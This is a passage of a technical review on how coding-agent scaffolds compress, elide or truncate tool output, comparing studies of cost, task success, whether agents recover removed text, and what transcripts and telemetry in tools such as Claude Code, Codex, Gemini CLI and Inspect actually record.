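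Weinberger and Hozez fixed this by leaving a command's output unchanged whenever it goes to another program or a file. In the next round of tests, this exempted 42% of the commands RTK-ML would otherwise have compressed with Claude Haiku, and 30% with Claude Sonnet. A compressor without this exemption would therefore often alter output that another program or a file was meant to receive.

Exact text matters for editing too. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt at each of 40 Go programming tasks and had to quote, character for character, the code it was replacing. Compressing the code it received cut the billed tokens by 73%, but the number of tasks with a usable edit fell from 27 to 15.

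A rule for shortening `pytest` output had a similar problem. It removed 31.9% of the tokens but kept only 56.1% of the details the researchers marked as important. A more careful version removed 15.3% of the tokens and kept 99.2% of those details.

### Hiding old results or summarizing them

Scaffolds can also wait until the model has used a result before shortening it. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared two ways of doing this. They ran SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, with a limit of 250 turns:

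- Elision kept the latest ten tool results, along with all of the model's own reasoning and commands.
- Summarization waited for 31 turns to accumulate, then had the model summarize the oldest 21 and kept the latest ten in full.

The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Everything kept | Elision | Summarization |
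|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods cut the cost by roughly half in four of the five configurations, and elision was the cheapest in four of the five. With Gemini with thinking, elision lowered the solve rate by 4 percentage points and summarization lowered it by 9. Both drops were statistically significant, although the paper concludes that neither method significantly reduced the solve rate.

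Summaries cost more partly because they require extra calls to the model, which made up as much as 7.2% of the total cost. Runs with summaries also tended to be longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they averaged 52 turns, compared with 44 for elision. The researchers suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

A combination of the two methods used elision from the start and added summaries only after many more turns. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, it cost 7% less than elision alone and 11% less than summarization alone. It needed careful tuning, because summarizing as early as before made it more expensive. In OpenHands, elision performed much worse with the ten-result window and matched summarization only when the scaffold kept 58 results.

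### Why changing old text can raise the bill

Elision saves tokens but loses the cache from the changed text onward. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, derived a rule for when this is worthwhile. Let *c* be the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. Removing *B* tokens saves *cB* on each of the *R* remaining calls, but the *S* tokens after the change cost the full price once more. Removal pays if:

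```
R × c × B > (1 - c) × S
```

Suppose a scaffold removes a 1,000-token result with 5,000 tokens after it, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price. The removal invalidates the cache for those 5,000 tokens, so they are billed once more at full price, which adds the cost of 4,500 full-price tokens. Each later call saves the cost of 100 full-price tokens, so the removal breaks even after 45 calls.

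A scaffold that keeps only the latest ten results makes such a change on every turn. Yang, Dong and colleagues tested this on 201 tasks with mini-SWE-agent. The table shows the change in cost compared with keeping everything, first for Qwen3.6-27B and then for Qwen3-Coder-30B:

| Method | No cache discount | Cached tokens at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Elision on every turn | −19%, −25% | +116%, +87% |
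| Elision only when the rule favours it | −26%, −21% | +3%, +2% |
| Summarization | −14%, +3% | +22%, +28% |

Cached tokens cost 2.5% to 10% of the full price on the Anthropic and OpenAI price lists that the paper cites. At those prices, the savings Lindenbauer and colleagues found can turn into a large extra cost. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, cost 19% less with summaries even when cached tokens were a tenth of the full price, but it solved 7.8 percentage points fewer tasks. Rewriting old results in the style of AgentDiet raised the cost by about 30% when the agent's own model did the rewriting, but by only 2.6% when a smaller model did it.

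A scaffold can avoid breaking the cache by shortening a result before it enters the conversation, as *CoACT* (2026), a paper on compressing tool output, also notes. This doesn't always save money either. When Yang, Dong and colleagues truncated long results on arrival, the average run grew from 52 to 60 commands and cost 4% more.

When the cost of finished SWE-agent runs was recalculated as if the agent had taken the same actions with less text, eliding tool output in batches or according to the rule would have saved 14% to 22% of the cost. In the real runs with elided output, the agent took 23 to 28 more steps, which cancelled the saving. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and scaffold was cheaper than leaving tool output intact across the full range of current prices.

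The rule saved more on long runs. With GLM-4.7-Flash, which averaged 171 steps, it lowered the cost by 12.7% at a tenth of the price, because each removal saved money on many later calls.

Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, tested 65 ways of shortening the conversation in nearly 35,000 runs and also found that savings depend on timing. For Qwen3.5-35B on SWE-bench, clearing old tool results only when the conversation reached a certain size cut the bill by 29% and left the success rate almost unchanged. Clearing them after every step cut the bill by only 5%. Summarizing the whole history used about as few tokens as clearing at a set size, but the success rate was 11 percentage points lower.

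With the same model on Terminal-Bench, eleven of twelve methods lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. All of them made runs slower, some by as much as 80%, even though they used far fewer tokens.

### When long output has to be shortened

Most of these studies measure average savings, but a size limit mainly protects against rare, very large results. The largest result in *TurnCost*'s data had 33,494 tokens, even though SWE-agent had already cut anything over 100,000 characters. At the example prices, a 33,000-token result that arrives after turn 10 of a 100-turn run adds $0.98, while a 200-token result adds about half a cent. Some build logs in Oin's benchmark were several times larger than *TurnCost*'s largest result and wouldn't fit in many context windows.

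Results of ordinary size can fill the window too. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent cut individual results to 10,000 characters, but it doesn't shorten its history. With Qwen3.8-27B and a window of 131,000 tokens, the conversation still overflowed in 11 of 45 runs on the hardest tasks and in 18 of 447 on the rest. Claude Code and OpenCode, which compact the conversation, each lost at most one run to overflow on the hardest tasks. But they solved few of the tasks where mini-SWE-agent had overflowed. One or both succeeded on 3 of the 11 tasks in the hardest group and 6 of the other 18.

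Preventing overflows made more difference with GLM-4.7-Flash. In tests by Yang, Dong and colleagues, eliding tool output according to the rule raised the share of tasks solved by 7.8 percentage points, because fewer runs reached the context limit. Long conversations are also common in everyday use. Satish and colleagues cite data on 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, where the sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens.

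A long context may also make the model less effective. Lindenbauer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models make poor use of information in the middle of long inputs. In three of their five configurations, the agent's solve rate was 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher with elision than with the full history. These gains were within the margin of error, and Gemini with thinking got worse. For Qwen3.5-35B on SWE-bench, the best method that Satish and colleagues tested beat the full history by only 0.7 points. At the lengths in these tests, the evidence that shortening prevents overflows is much stronger than the evidence that it helps a model reason.

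## Do agents go back for what was removed?

A common defence of short previews is that they lose nothing, because the agent can open the full output or run the command again. But the missing text helps only if the agent actually gets it back, which requires four things:

- The agent knows that text is missing.
- It has a reason to want the text.
- It has a way to get the text that works.
- It reads the part that matters.

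Scaffolds don't always give agents a working way to retrieve removed output. Claude Code gives the model no path to the full output of a failed command, and a fault in Cursor's command-line program destroyed text from medium-length results.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examined what agents do when a result they need from an earlier step is missing. Some carried on without mentioning the loss. Others mentioned it but used an invalid substitute, or started to rebuild the result and stopped too early.

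### How an agent learns that text is missing

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to different signs that a result is incomplete. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match that name. An agent that cancels the first one without checking may cancel the wrong flight.

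The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking the user. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| First match, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| First match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| First match, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
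| First match, with a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The note made no difference to the earlier models. When the researchers asked separately, most of these models answered that more reservations might exist, but most of the models that said this still acted without looking for them in the majority of runs.

The newest models opened the second reservation every time the tool gave a total of two. More reasoning had a similar effect on an older model, gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second reservation in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and over 90% at high effort.

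More capable models therefore respond much better to a clear sign of a second match, but they still need that sign. Without it, the newest models acted almost as often as when only one reservation existed.

Many tools don't indicate that a result is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues point out that MCP has no standard field for marking a tool result as partial. They had a language model classify lookup tools from MCP servers and agent toolkits, and about two in five of those that limit their results didn't indicate when more existed. They also added a second customer to a customer-service benchmark, with the same name and zip code as the original customer. When the lookup returned only the added one, even the two newest models tested changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

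Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) run an MCP middleware that shortens long results for agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Their paper, *Agents Don't Paginate*, reports that 37% of calls to one tool exceeded 8,000 tokens, but in the middleware's logs of everyday use, no agent ever requested the second part of an overlong result before going on to its next step.

This finding comes from a single deployment, and the researchers couldn't confirm it elsewhere. They also counted only explicit requests for the next part, but an agent may get the missing item by sending a more specific query instead.

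### Old results and a recall tool

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested whether a dedicated recovery tool helps. They built a scaffold with five ways of handling a growing conversation:

1. Keep everything, and end the run with an error if the context window overflows.
2. Elide old tool results.
3. Elide old results, but store the originals and give the agent a recall tool that returns them.
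4. Summarize the oldest part of the conversation.
5. Elide with recall when the conversation reaches 60% of the usable window, and summarize if it still exceeds 85%.

They tested each policy with context windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. The models were Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3, and the tasks were the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

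The table shows how many percentage points the four shortening policies added to the success rate, on average, compared with keeping everything. The last column gives the average number of recall calls per task when the tool was available.

| Context window | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Recall calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 | 0.540 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 | 0.069 |
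| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.011 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.007 |

Most of the gain came from preventing overflows. When nothing was removed, the conversation overflowed in 78.7% of SWE-bench runs at the smallest context window and 8.7% at the largest. It never overflowed under the other policies.

The recall tool did not measurably improve the success rate. Policies 2 and 3 differ only in whether the agent has the tool, which allows 32 matched comparisons across models, benchmarks and window sizes. The success rate was higher with recall in 15, lower in 14 and equal in 3. On average, it was 0.36 percentage points lower with recall (0.40 higher on SWE-bench Verified and 1.12 lower on Terminal-Bench). The Terminal-Bench difference amounts to one task in 89, and each task ran only once per setting, so this is not evidence that recall does harm.

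Agents rarely used the tool. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no agent called it. Most calls came from the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B. In the setting where it called the tool most, it averaged 4.3 calls per task but scored 3.4 points lower than without the tool. The largest Nemotron and Mistral averaged at most one call per eleven tasks in any setting.

However, these figures don't show how often agents went back for old text, because Fan and colleagues counted only calls to the recall tool. Agents could also reread the file or rerun the command. The placeholder for an elided result suggested this, and the recall tool's description said it was often possible. The comparison therefore shows the value of adding one more way to recover text, not the value of recovery itself.

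The elided results were also old. The scaffold always kept at least the last two turns in full, so the model had read each result and had a chance to act on it before it was removed. An agent that has noted the name of a failing test may not need the log again. With a spill file, the model has never read most of the text, so it can't judge from memory whether the rest is worth opening.

### Seen and unseen text

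Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues compared these two situations in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026). They ran two coding agents, mini-SWE-agent and Trae, on 100 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The scaffold replaced randomly chosen tool outputs with a one-line note, either two turns later or immediately, before the model had read the output.

The table shows the results when the scaffold deleted half of the outputs. An output counts as reread if the agent read mostly the same lines of a file again. Without deletion, mini-SWE-agent solved 72.6 tasks on average and Trae solved 74.6.

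| Agent and time of deletion | Kept outputs reread | Deleted outputs reread | Tasks solved | Change in median turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, after two turns | 12% | 18% | 73 | +21% |
| mini-SWE-agent, immediately | 10% | 25% | 72 | +86% |
| Trae, after two turns | 9% | 27% | 72 | +19% |
| Trae, immediately | 7% | 36% | 73 | +111% |

Agents do go back for what was removed, even if they seldom use a recall tool. The outputs were deleted at random, so the extra rereading of deleted outputs must be a response to the deletion. Agents also went back more often when the model had never seen the text. They solved about as many tasks but needed up to twice as many turns, so success rates didn't reflect the extra work.

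Even so, the agents never reread most of the deleted file contents. The measure covers only file reading, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have gone back for a build log or test output.

Deleting every output did much more harm when the agents had not seen the text first. The agents still solved 69 and 70 tasks when the scaffold deleted each output after two turns, but when it deleted outputs immediately, mini-SWE-agent solved 14 and Trae solved none. With immediate deletion, the agents could not recover the text by trying again, because the scaffold deleted the new output too.

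The form of the deletion mattered too. When the scaffold immediately removed a random half of the tokens from every output, instead of removing half of the outputs entirely, Trae solved only 29 tasks. It sometimes mistook the fragments for damage to the project's files and tried to repair them, even though each output included a note about the deletion. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that this confusion explains the drop, but they didn't test it.

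### When the agent has another source

An agent may know that the full output exists and be able to open it, but see no reason to. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) found this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. They gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required a simulation. In one setup, the scaffold put the simulator's report in the conversation, cutting the middle out of reports longer than 100,000 characters. In the other, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents with line numbers.

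With the table of contents, GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 10%.

The GPT models usually answered from another file instead. PHREEQC can write selected values to a separate file, with more digits than in the report, and the agents had requested such files. For one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut this to 2.750 instead of rounding it to 2.751, and so chose a wrong option.

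#### Where the accuracy was lost

PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls and find the step where each run failed. The table covers the 137 questions with numerical answers.

| Step | GPT-5.1, full report | GPT-5.1, contents only | GPT-5.2, full report | GPT-5.2, contents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation produced the right value | 52.6% | 54.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
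| Agent received it, if produced | 98.6% | 85.3% | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| Agent answered correctly, if received | 94.4% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 82.4% |

The agents ran the simulations about equally well in both setups. They lost accuracy afterwards because they either never read the right value or read it and chose the wrong answer.

Across all runs and questions, the table of contents lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, though the GPT-5.2 drop wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy changed by less than one point for GPT-5.4, Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

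A replay gave stronger evidence about GPT-5.2. The researchers stopped its runs after the first successful simulation and continued each from that point with either the full report or the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the full report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

#### Telling the agent which file to trust

When an added instruction told the agents that the report was authoritative and that values in other files could match a wrong option, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 almost always opened the report. Once they had received the right value, they answered correctly about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2's accuracy returned to its level with the full report, while GPT-5.1's stayed about five points below. An instruction to round correctly, which didn't mention the report, didn't consistently help.

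The loss of accuracy depends on the unusual design of the questions, whose options often differed only in the last digit. For many purposes the longer number would be just as good. But GPT-5.4 also ignored the report in 97 of 145 questions that had no answer options, so the habit doesn't depend on the options. These are older models, run without a reasoning setting, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether newer ones do the same.

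For errors and warnings, an agent's habit of relying on its own file matters more than the rounding, because that file contains only the values the agent asked for. If the report contains anything unexpected, the agent won't see it.

### Unneeded text or unnoticed loss?

Agents that rarely recover removed text either don't need it or can't tell that they do. Some evidence suggests that they don't need it. Fan and colleagues' agents did as well without the recall tool, and GitHub's agents rarely opened the originals once its compressor stopped compressing source code. In Sehgal and colleagues' main experiment, the agent found the culprit's name elsewhere.

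Other results support the second. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the newest models checked for another reservation whenever they had a clear sign of one but hardly ever otherwise, even though they needed the second record just as much when there was no sign.

A count of opened files can't show which explanation is right, because the count would be low under both. The success rate isn't enough either, because agents can make up for missing text with extra work, as Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found, and a benchmark may not test for the removed fact.

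An experiment could separate the two explanations if the researchers knew in advance which text the agent needed. They could insert a line that changes the correct answer into half of a set of long outputs, chosen at random. They would then decide, also at random, whether the scaffold removes the part where that line is or would have been:

| | Scaffold delivers that part | Scaffold removes that part |
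|---|---|---|
| Important line present | A | B |
| No important line | C | D |

If agents can tell when they need the missing text, they will open the full output more often in group B than in group D. If they can't tell, they will open it equally often in both, and their answers will be worse in B than in A. If answers are equally good in A and B and agents seldom open the full output, they didn't need the missing text, perhaps because the same fact was available elsewhere.

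Each existing study includes part of this design. Zhao and colleagues controlled whether a second record existed and what sign the agent received, but they used short search results. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues removed text at random without knowing which outputs the agent still needed. Neither group planted warnings in long command output and checked whether the agent's final report included them.

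### The warning nobody expected

Zhao and colleagues also prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, the agent is equally likely in both cases to act before asking the user. Similar reasoning applies to truncated output until the agent opens the full text.

Suppose the customer migration runs twice and the scaffold keeps the first and last 128 lines each time. One run has the warning about 312 skipped rows at line 1,400, and the other has an ordinary progress message there. The model receives the same text in both cases, including "Done", an exit status of zero and a marker for 1,744 missing lines. The probability that it opens the full output must therefore also be the same:

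```
P(open | warning removed) = P(open | no warning)
```

An agent that opens 2% of such outputs will miss 98% of such warnings, however capable it is. To catch them all, it would have to check every shortened output, which would use up much of what the shortening saved. Searching the file for words such as "warning" uses far fewer tokens than reading it, but works only if the message contains one of those words.

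Skipping the file can be sensible. If one successful command in a thousand hides an important warning, an agent that never opens the file will usually miss nothing important.

The scaffold could make the two migrations look different by including the number of warning lines in its marker. The newest models responded well to this kind of sign. But the scaffold can count only messages that its rules recognise, so the marker would still not reflect an unfamiliar warning.

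Even if the agent opens the file, it may not act on what it finds. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments that contained ready-made solutions to their tasks. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. In over 90% of attempts on AppWorld, another benchmark, they saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but fewer than 7% used it. Some models may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, a reason that wouldn't apply to a warning. But if the agents overlooked what they weren't looking for, an agent that opened the migration's full output could also miss the line about the skipped rows.

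## Which version of the output ends up in the log?

When a scaffold or gateway shortens a tool's result, a complete log of the produced output differs from a complete log of the delivered output. The first shows what the tool reported, while the second shows what the agent could have known, so reviewers can draw opposite conclusions depending on which log they read.

Suppose the agent that ran the customer migration reports no errors or warnings. The script printed a warning about 312 skipped rows, but the scaffold removed that line before the output reached the model. The report is wrong, but it is honest because it matches everything the model received. A reviewer who has only the produced output may accuse the agent of ignoring or hiding the warning, while one who has only the delivered output will accept the report. A reviewer needs both versions to establish that the report is wrong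 and that the scaffold caused the mistake.

Neither log proves what changed in the system. A program's output can be wrong about what the program did, and the scaffold's record of the program can be wrong too, as when Joshi's scaffold reported a timeout for a command that went on to make its change. In *Harness or Model?*, Mohsen Arjmandi stopped every agent still working after 20 minutes and then tested the code it had left. Of the 81 runs stopped this way, 22 had produced a working fix, although their logs ended with a cancellation. To find out whether a change took place, a reviewer has to examine the system itself, for example by counting the records in the new table.

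### What a gateway log contains

A gateway handles calls from many agents, whichever scaffold they use, so it is an attractive place to keep records. Its log's contents depend on whether it records a result before or after shortening it.

Suppose a tool server runs the migration and returns all 120,000 characters, with the warning at line 1,400. The gateway passes on the first and last 15,000 characters, which leaves out lines 251 to 1,750.

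| When the gateway logs the result | What the log contains | Warning in the log | What a reviewer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shortening it | All 120,000 characters | yes | Whether the model received the warning |
| After shortening it | The 30,000 characters that the gateway passed on | no | Whether the tool printed a warning |
| Before shortening it, with a limit of 2,000 characters per entry | The first 33 lines | no | What the tool printed after that, and what the model received |
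| Never, because the agent ran the script in its own shell | Nothing | no | Whether the script ran at all |

A log from a gateway between the agent and its tools can't show on its own what the model received. Even if the gateway writes the log after shortening the output, the scaffold can shorten the text again before the model gets it. Claude Code, for instance, applies its 50,000-character limit to an MCP result after the result has left the gateway.

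A log written before the output is cut may be incomplete too, because the gateway receives only what the tool server sends. The tool that Singh and colleagues tested for the BV-BRC database drops a genome's quality measures before any gateway could log them.

### What a scaffold transcript contains

The scaffold receives the tool's output and sends text to the model, so it could record both. Its transcript may still contain only one of them, or neither in full. In the next table, the agent runs the migration in its own shell, and the scaffold normally gives the model the first and last 5,000 characters of output. The last row shows a scaffold that uses a spill file instead.

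| What the transcript stores | What it contains after the migration | Warning in the transcript | Does it show what the model received? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output as the scaffold captured it | All 120,000 characters | yes | Only if it also records the cut |
| The text sent to the model | 10,000 characters | no | yes |
| The text sent to the model, until elision replaces it | A placeholder such as "exit 0, 2,000 lines" | no | no |
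| A preview with its own limit of 2,000 characters | The first 33 lines | no | Only in part |
| The preview and path sent to the model | A preview, with the rest in a spill file | Only in the file, while it exists | yes |

A transcript can hold less than the model received if the scaffold edits it later. *Handling large tool results* describes two limits that developers can set in Langroid, a framework for building agents. One truncates a result before the model receives it, and the other shortens it again after the model has responded. If a developer sets these limits to 2,000 and 200 tokens, the model receives 2,000 tokens, but the edited message keeps only 200.

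Removing tool output from the history can make an accurate report look made up. Suppose the model reads the warning and tells the user that 312 rows had invalid dates. If the scaffold then removes the warning, a reviewer who searches the history won't find it and may conclude that the agent invented the number.

The full output the tool produced may not exist anywhere after the call. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes an option that saves the full text of a long result, but it is off by default. Without it, ToolRegistry puts the original size at the top of the shortened text and keeps no copy of the rest. Pydantic's agent software keeps the full text when it uses a spill file. When it truncates or summarizes instead, it doesn't keep the full text, and it adds a marker with an instruction for the model to run the tool again. Rerunning the tool may help the agent, but it doesn't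 restore the record, because a second run of the migration would start from a database that the first run had already changed.

Some scaffolds send a separate copy of each result to an audit program, and this copy can have its own size limit. LangChain includes the tool's arguments in full in these messages but limits the output, to keep the messages small while leaving enough output to be useful. The audit program could therefore confirm that the agent ran the migration but miss the skipped rows if that part of the output was cut.

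### A test of truncation that the archive could not settle

Arjmandi's study shows the problems a short record can cause for a researcher. Its main purpose was to compare the scaffolds that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models with deepagents, which works with models from many companies. Each run had its own virtual machine, and every message from the scaffold went into an append-only log, where the software could add entries but not change old ones.

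After the main runs in August 2026, Arjmandi tested whether deepagents cost more because it gave the model longer tool output. By default, it cut results at 100,000 bytes. The test lowered this to 30,000 bytes, which is closer to the limits of the companies' own scaffolds, and ran 12 tasks once with each of two models:

| Model | Cost per run in the main study | Change with the lower limit (95% interval) | Input tokens per run |
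|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3.68 | −$0.25 (−$0.70 to +$0.22) | 3.47 million → 3.00 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.13 | +$0.30 (−$0.43 to +$1.13) | 1.37 million → 1.61 million |

The first version of the paper concluded that truncation didn't explain the higher cost, because cost, tokens and the share of cached tokens hardly changed in the test. Arjmandi withdrew this conclusion in September. The interval for GPT-5.5 runs from a 20% saving to a 53% increase. The test was also run on a different day from the main runs, with fewer runs in parallel. The unchanged share of cached tokens, 48%, came from an accounting error.

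The most basic problem was that the archive stored tool results only as 2,000-character previews. The study kept two records of each run, the append-only log and a trace of the messages between its components, and both had this limit. Arjmandi examined 5,325 results from the main runs and 2,664 from the test and found none longer than that limit. A result that filled the preview could originally have been 2,001 characters long or 90,000.

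The limit may never have taken effect. In Liu and Han's tests of other scaffolds, nine in ten results had about 3,000 characters or fewer, a tenth of the lower limit. If every result in Arjmandi's test was below 30,000 bytes, the two settings were identical in practice, and something else caused the changes in cost. If many were above it, the test provides some evidence about truncation, though not much with 12 tasks. We can't tell from the archive which was the case. The original length of each result would have been enough to tell, and Arjmandi now recommends logging it, along with whether the limit took effect.

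The software that added up token use had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents, which made deepagents look far more expensive than it was. Arjmandi could recalculate the costs because the archive still had the original usage figures for each turn. But the archive had no original figures for the length of tool output, so the question about truncation remained unanswered.

For the main runs, the corrected costs were within 2% of what OpenAI had charged but 29% below what Anthropic had charged. On the Anthropic account, 58 runs had ended before the scaffold could report their token use, which probably explains most of the difference. Arjmandi found the shortfall by checking the account balances and could not have measured it from the log alone.

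### What Claude Code records

Coding agents usually produce two kinds of record, a transcript and telemetry. The transcript is a local file that lets the user resume a conversation. Telemetry is a stream of events that the scaffold sends to a monitoring system, often in the widely supported OpenTelemetry format. An organisation that wants to review many agents' work in one place will usually rely on telemetry.

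Anthropic's *Manage sessions* describes Claude Code's transcript as a file with one entry per line, including messages, tool calls and tool results. Claude Code keeps these files for 30 days by default, but users can change this period or turn transcripts off. If someone notices the missing customers two months after the migration, the transcript will probably be gone.

Asking the agent what a tool printed is a poor substitute for reading the log. When a user resumes a conversation that Claude Code has compacted, the model gets the latest summary in place of the messages it covers, along with the messages it doesn't cover. If the user then asks what a migration printed, the model may answer from the summary.

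The standard telemetry event for a completed tool call contains the tool's name, the duration, the size of the result in bytes and whether the call succeeded, but not the text of a successful result. Anthropic's monitoring documentation doesn't specify whether the size is measured before or after Claude Code shortens the result. For the migration, this event would show only that the command succeeded and a size in bytes.

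The success field can also repeat an earlier mistake. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, Claude Code didn't mark the piped commands that ran no tests as errors, so the telemetry would presumably list them as successes.

#### Recording the text of results

Organisations using Claude Code can turn on a more detailed record that includes the output of shell commands. This record is part of a tracing feature still in beta, and the text of tool results has its own setting. Claude Code cuts each text at 60 KB by default and adds a truncation flag and the original length.

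The truncation flag marks only this cut, not any shortening of the output given to the model. Claude Code gives the model only a preview of a successful 40,000-character output. If the telemetry stores the full text, the record will have no truncation flag because the text is below 60 KB, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the model read all of it.

The detailed record also omits the output of tool calls that raise an error, because Claude Code writes the entry only when a call returns successfully. Reviewers may need this output most. The omission probably extends to shell commands that exit with a failure, since Anthropic lists "ShellError" as an example of an error type. The standard event can include the error message, but only if the organisation turns on another setting. Claude Code also gives the model the least text for failed commands.

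#### Recording whole requests

An organisation can see exactly what the model received by having Claude Code log its complete requests. Of the two ways to do this, only one is reliable for long conversations.

The first puts each request in the telemetry, cut at 60 KB. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions took up 16,600 tokens, or roughly 66,000 characters at four characters per token. Depending on the order of the fields, this fixed text could fill the entire 60 KB and leave no room for the conversation. Longer conversations make the problem worse because the newest tool result comes last. If the cut keeps the beginning of the request, the log will omit the text the model is responding to.

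The other way saves each request to a file without cutting it. A reviewer can then see the delivered output for every call, including any previews and placeholders. The files take up a lot of space because each request repeats the conversation so far. In the earlier example with 50 calls, they would contain about 10 million characters of tool output. Even these files wouldn't contain the migration's warning if Claude Code had removed it before sending the request.

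### What Codex and Gemini CLI record

Codex exports telemetry only if the user turns it on. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the exported event for a tool result contains the duration, whether the call succeeded and an "output snippet". OpenAI doesn't say how long the snippet is or mention a field for the output's original length. A reviewer who finds no warning in the snippet can't tell how much text is missing. Codex also exports counts of successful and failed calls for each tool, and the migration would be counted as a success.

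Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, can log an event each time it truncates a tool's output. Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* lists the event's fields, which include the tool's name, the output's length before and after the cut, and the threshold that triggered it. This is close to what Arjmandi recommends. If users turn on telemetry, which is off by default, a reviewer can list every result that Gemini CLI truncated and see how much it removed.

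Linking a truncation event to a particular tool call can be difficult, because the event includes an identifier for the user's prompt but not for the call, and one prompt can lead to dozens of shell commands. The reviewer would have to match events to calls by time or length. The standard event for a tool call contains the length of the result but not the text.

Gemini CLI can also export detailed traces, whose field names follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. Google describes one field, `gen_ai.output.messages`, as "output data or results", without specifying whether the text is recorded before or after it is cut. Two products could use the same field for different versions of the output, so a reviewer comparing their logs would need to know which version each one records.

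### What Inspect records

Inspect, a framework for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps more than one version of a tool's output. AISI's *Options* gives a default limit of 16,384 bytes for tool output, and its *inspect_ai.event* describes three relevant log entries.

The entry for a tool call contains the result and, if Inspect truncated it, two byte counts labeled "from" and "to". For the migration, these would presumably be about 120,000 and 16,384, so a reviewer would know that about 100,000 bytes were missing. AISI describes the result as the function's return value, which doesn't make clear whether the log stores the full or the truncated version.

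The entry for a model call contains the messages the model received in that call, so it directly records the tool output that reached the model. A reviewer can use it to check whether a warning included in an earlier call was still in the model's input when the model wrote its final answer.

The third entry covers commands run in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. Inspect writes this entry close to the tool but includes at most 100 lines of output. For the migration, that is about 6,000 characters, just over a third of what the model received. So an entry written closer to the tool is not always more complete.

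Inspect also applies another limit earlier. If a command prints more than 10 MiB to standard output or standard error, Inspect raises an error and by default reports it to the model, according to UK AISI's *Custom Tools*. The byte counts probably wouldn't reflect this loss, because Inspect treats the call as failed rather than the result as truncated.

The table compares the records in which a reviewer would look for the output of a successful command:

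| Record | Text of the output | Evidence that the model received a shortened version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, standard event | none | none |
| Claude Code, detailed tracing | up to 60 KB by default | none, since the flag covers only the telemetry's own cut |
| Claude Code, requests saved to files | as the model received it | any truncation marker in the text |
| Codex, tool result event | a snippet | none listed |
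| Gemini CLI, tool call and truncation events | none | length before and after the cut |
| Inspect | the tool result and the model's input | byte counts and any truncation marker |

### Losses when someone exports a log

A service can store a log in full and then shorten it when someone downloads it. In the forum thread *Why are dataset logs truncated?*, urukalo reported this problem with Google's logs of requests to its models. The web page showed each prompt and response in full, but the exported files contained only about 205 to 230 characters of each. The fault affected every export format and had lasted for a couple of months.

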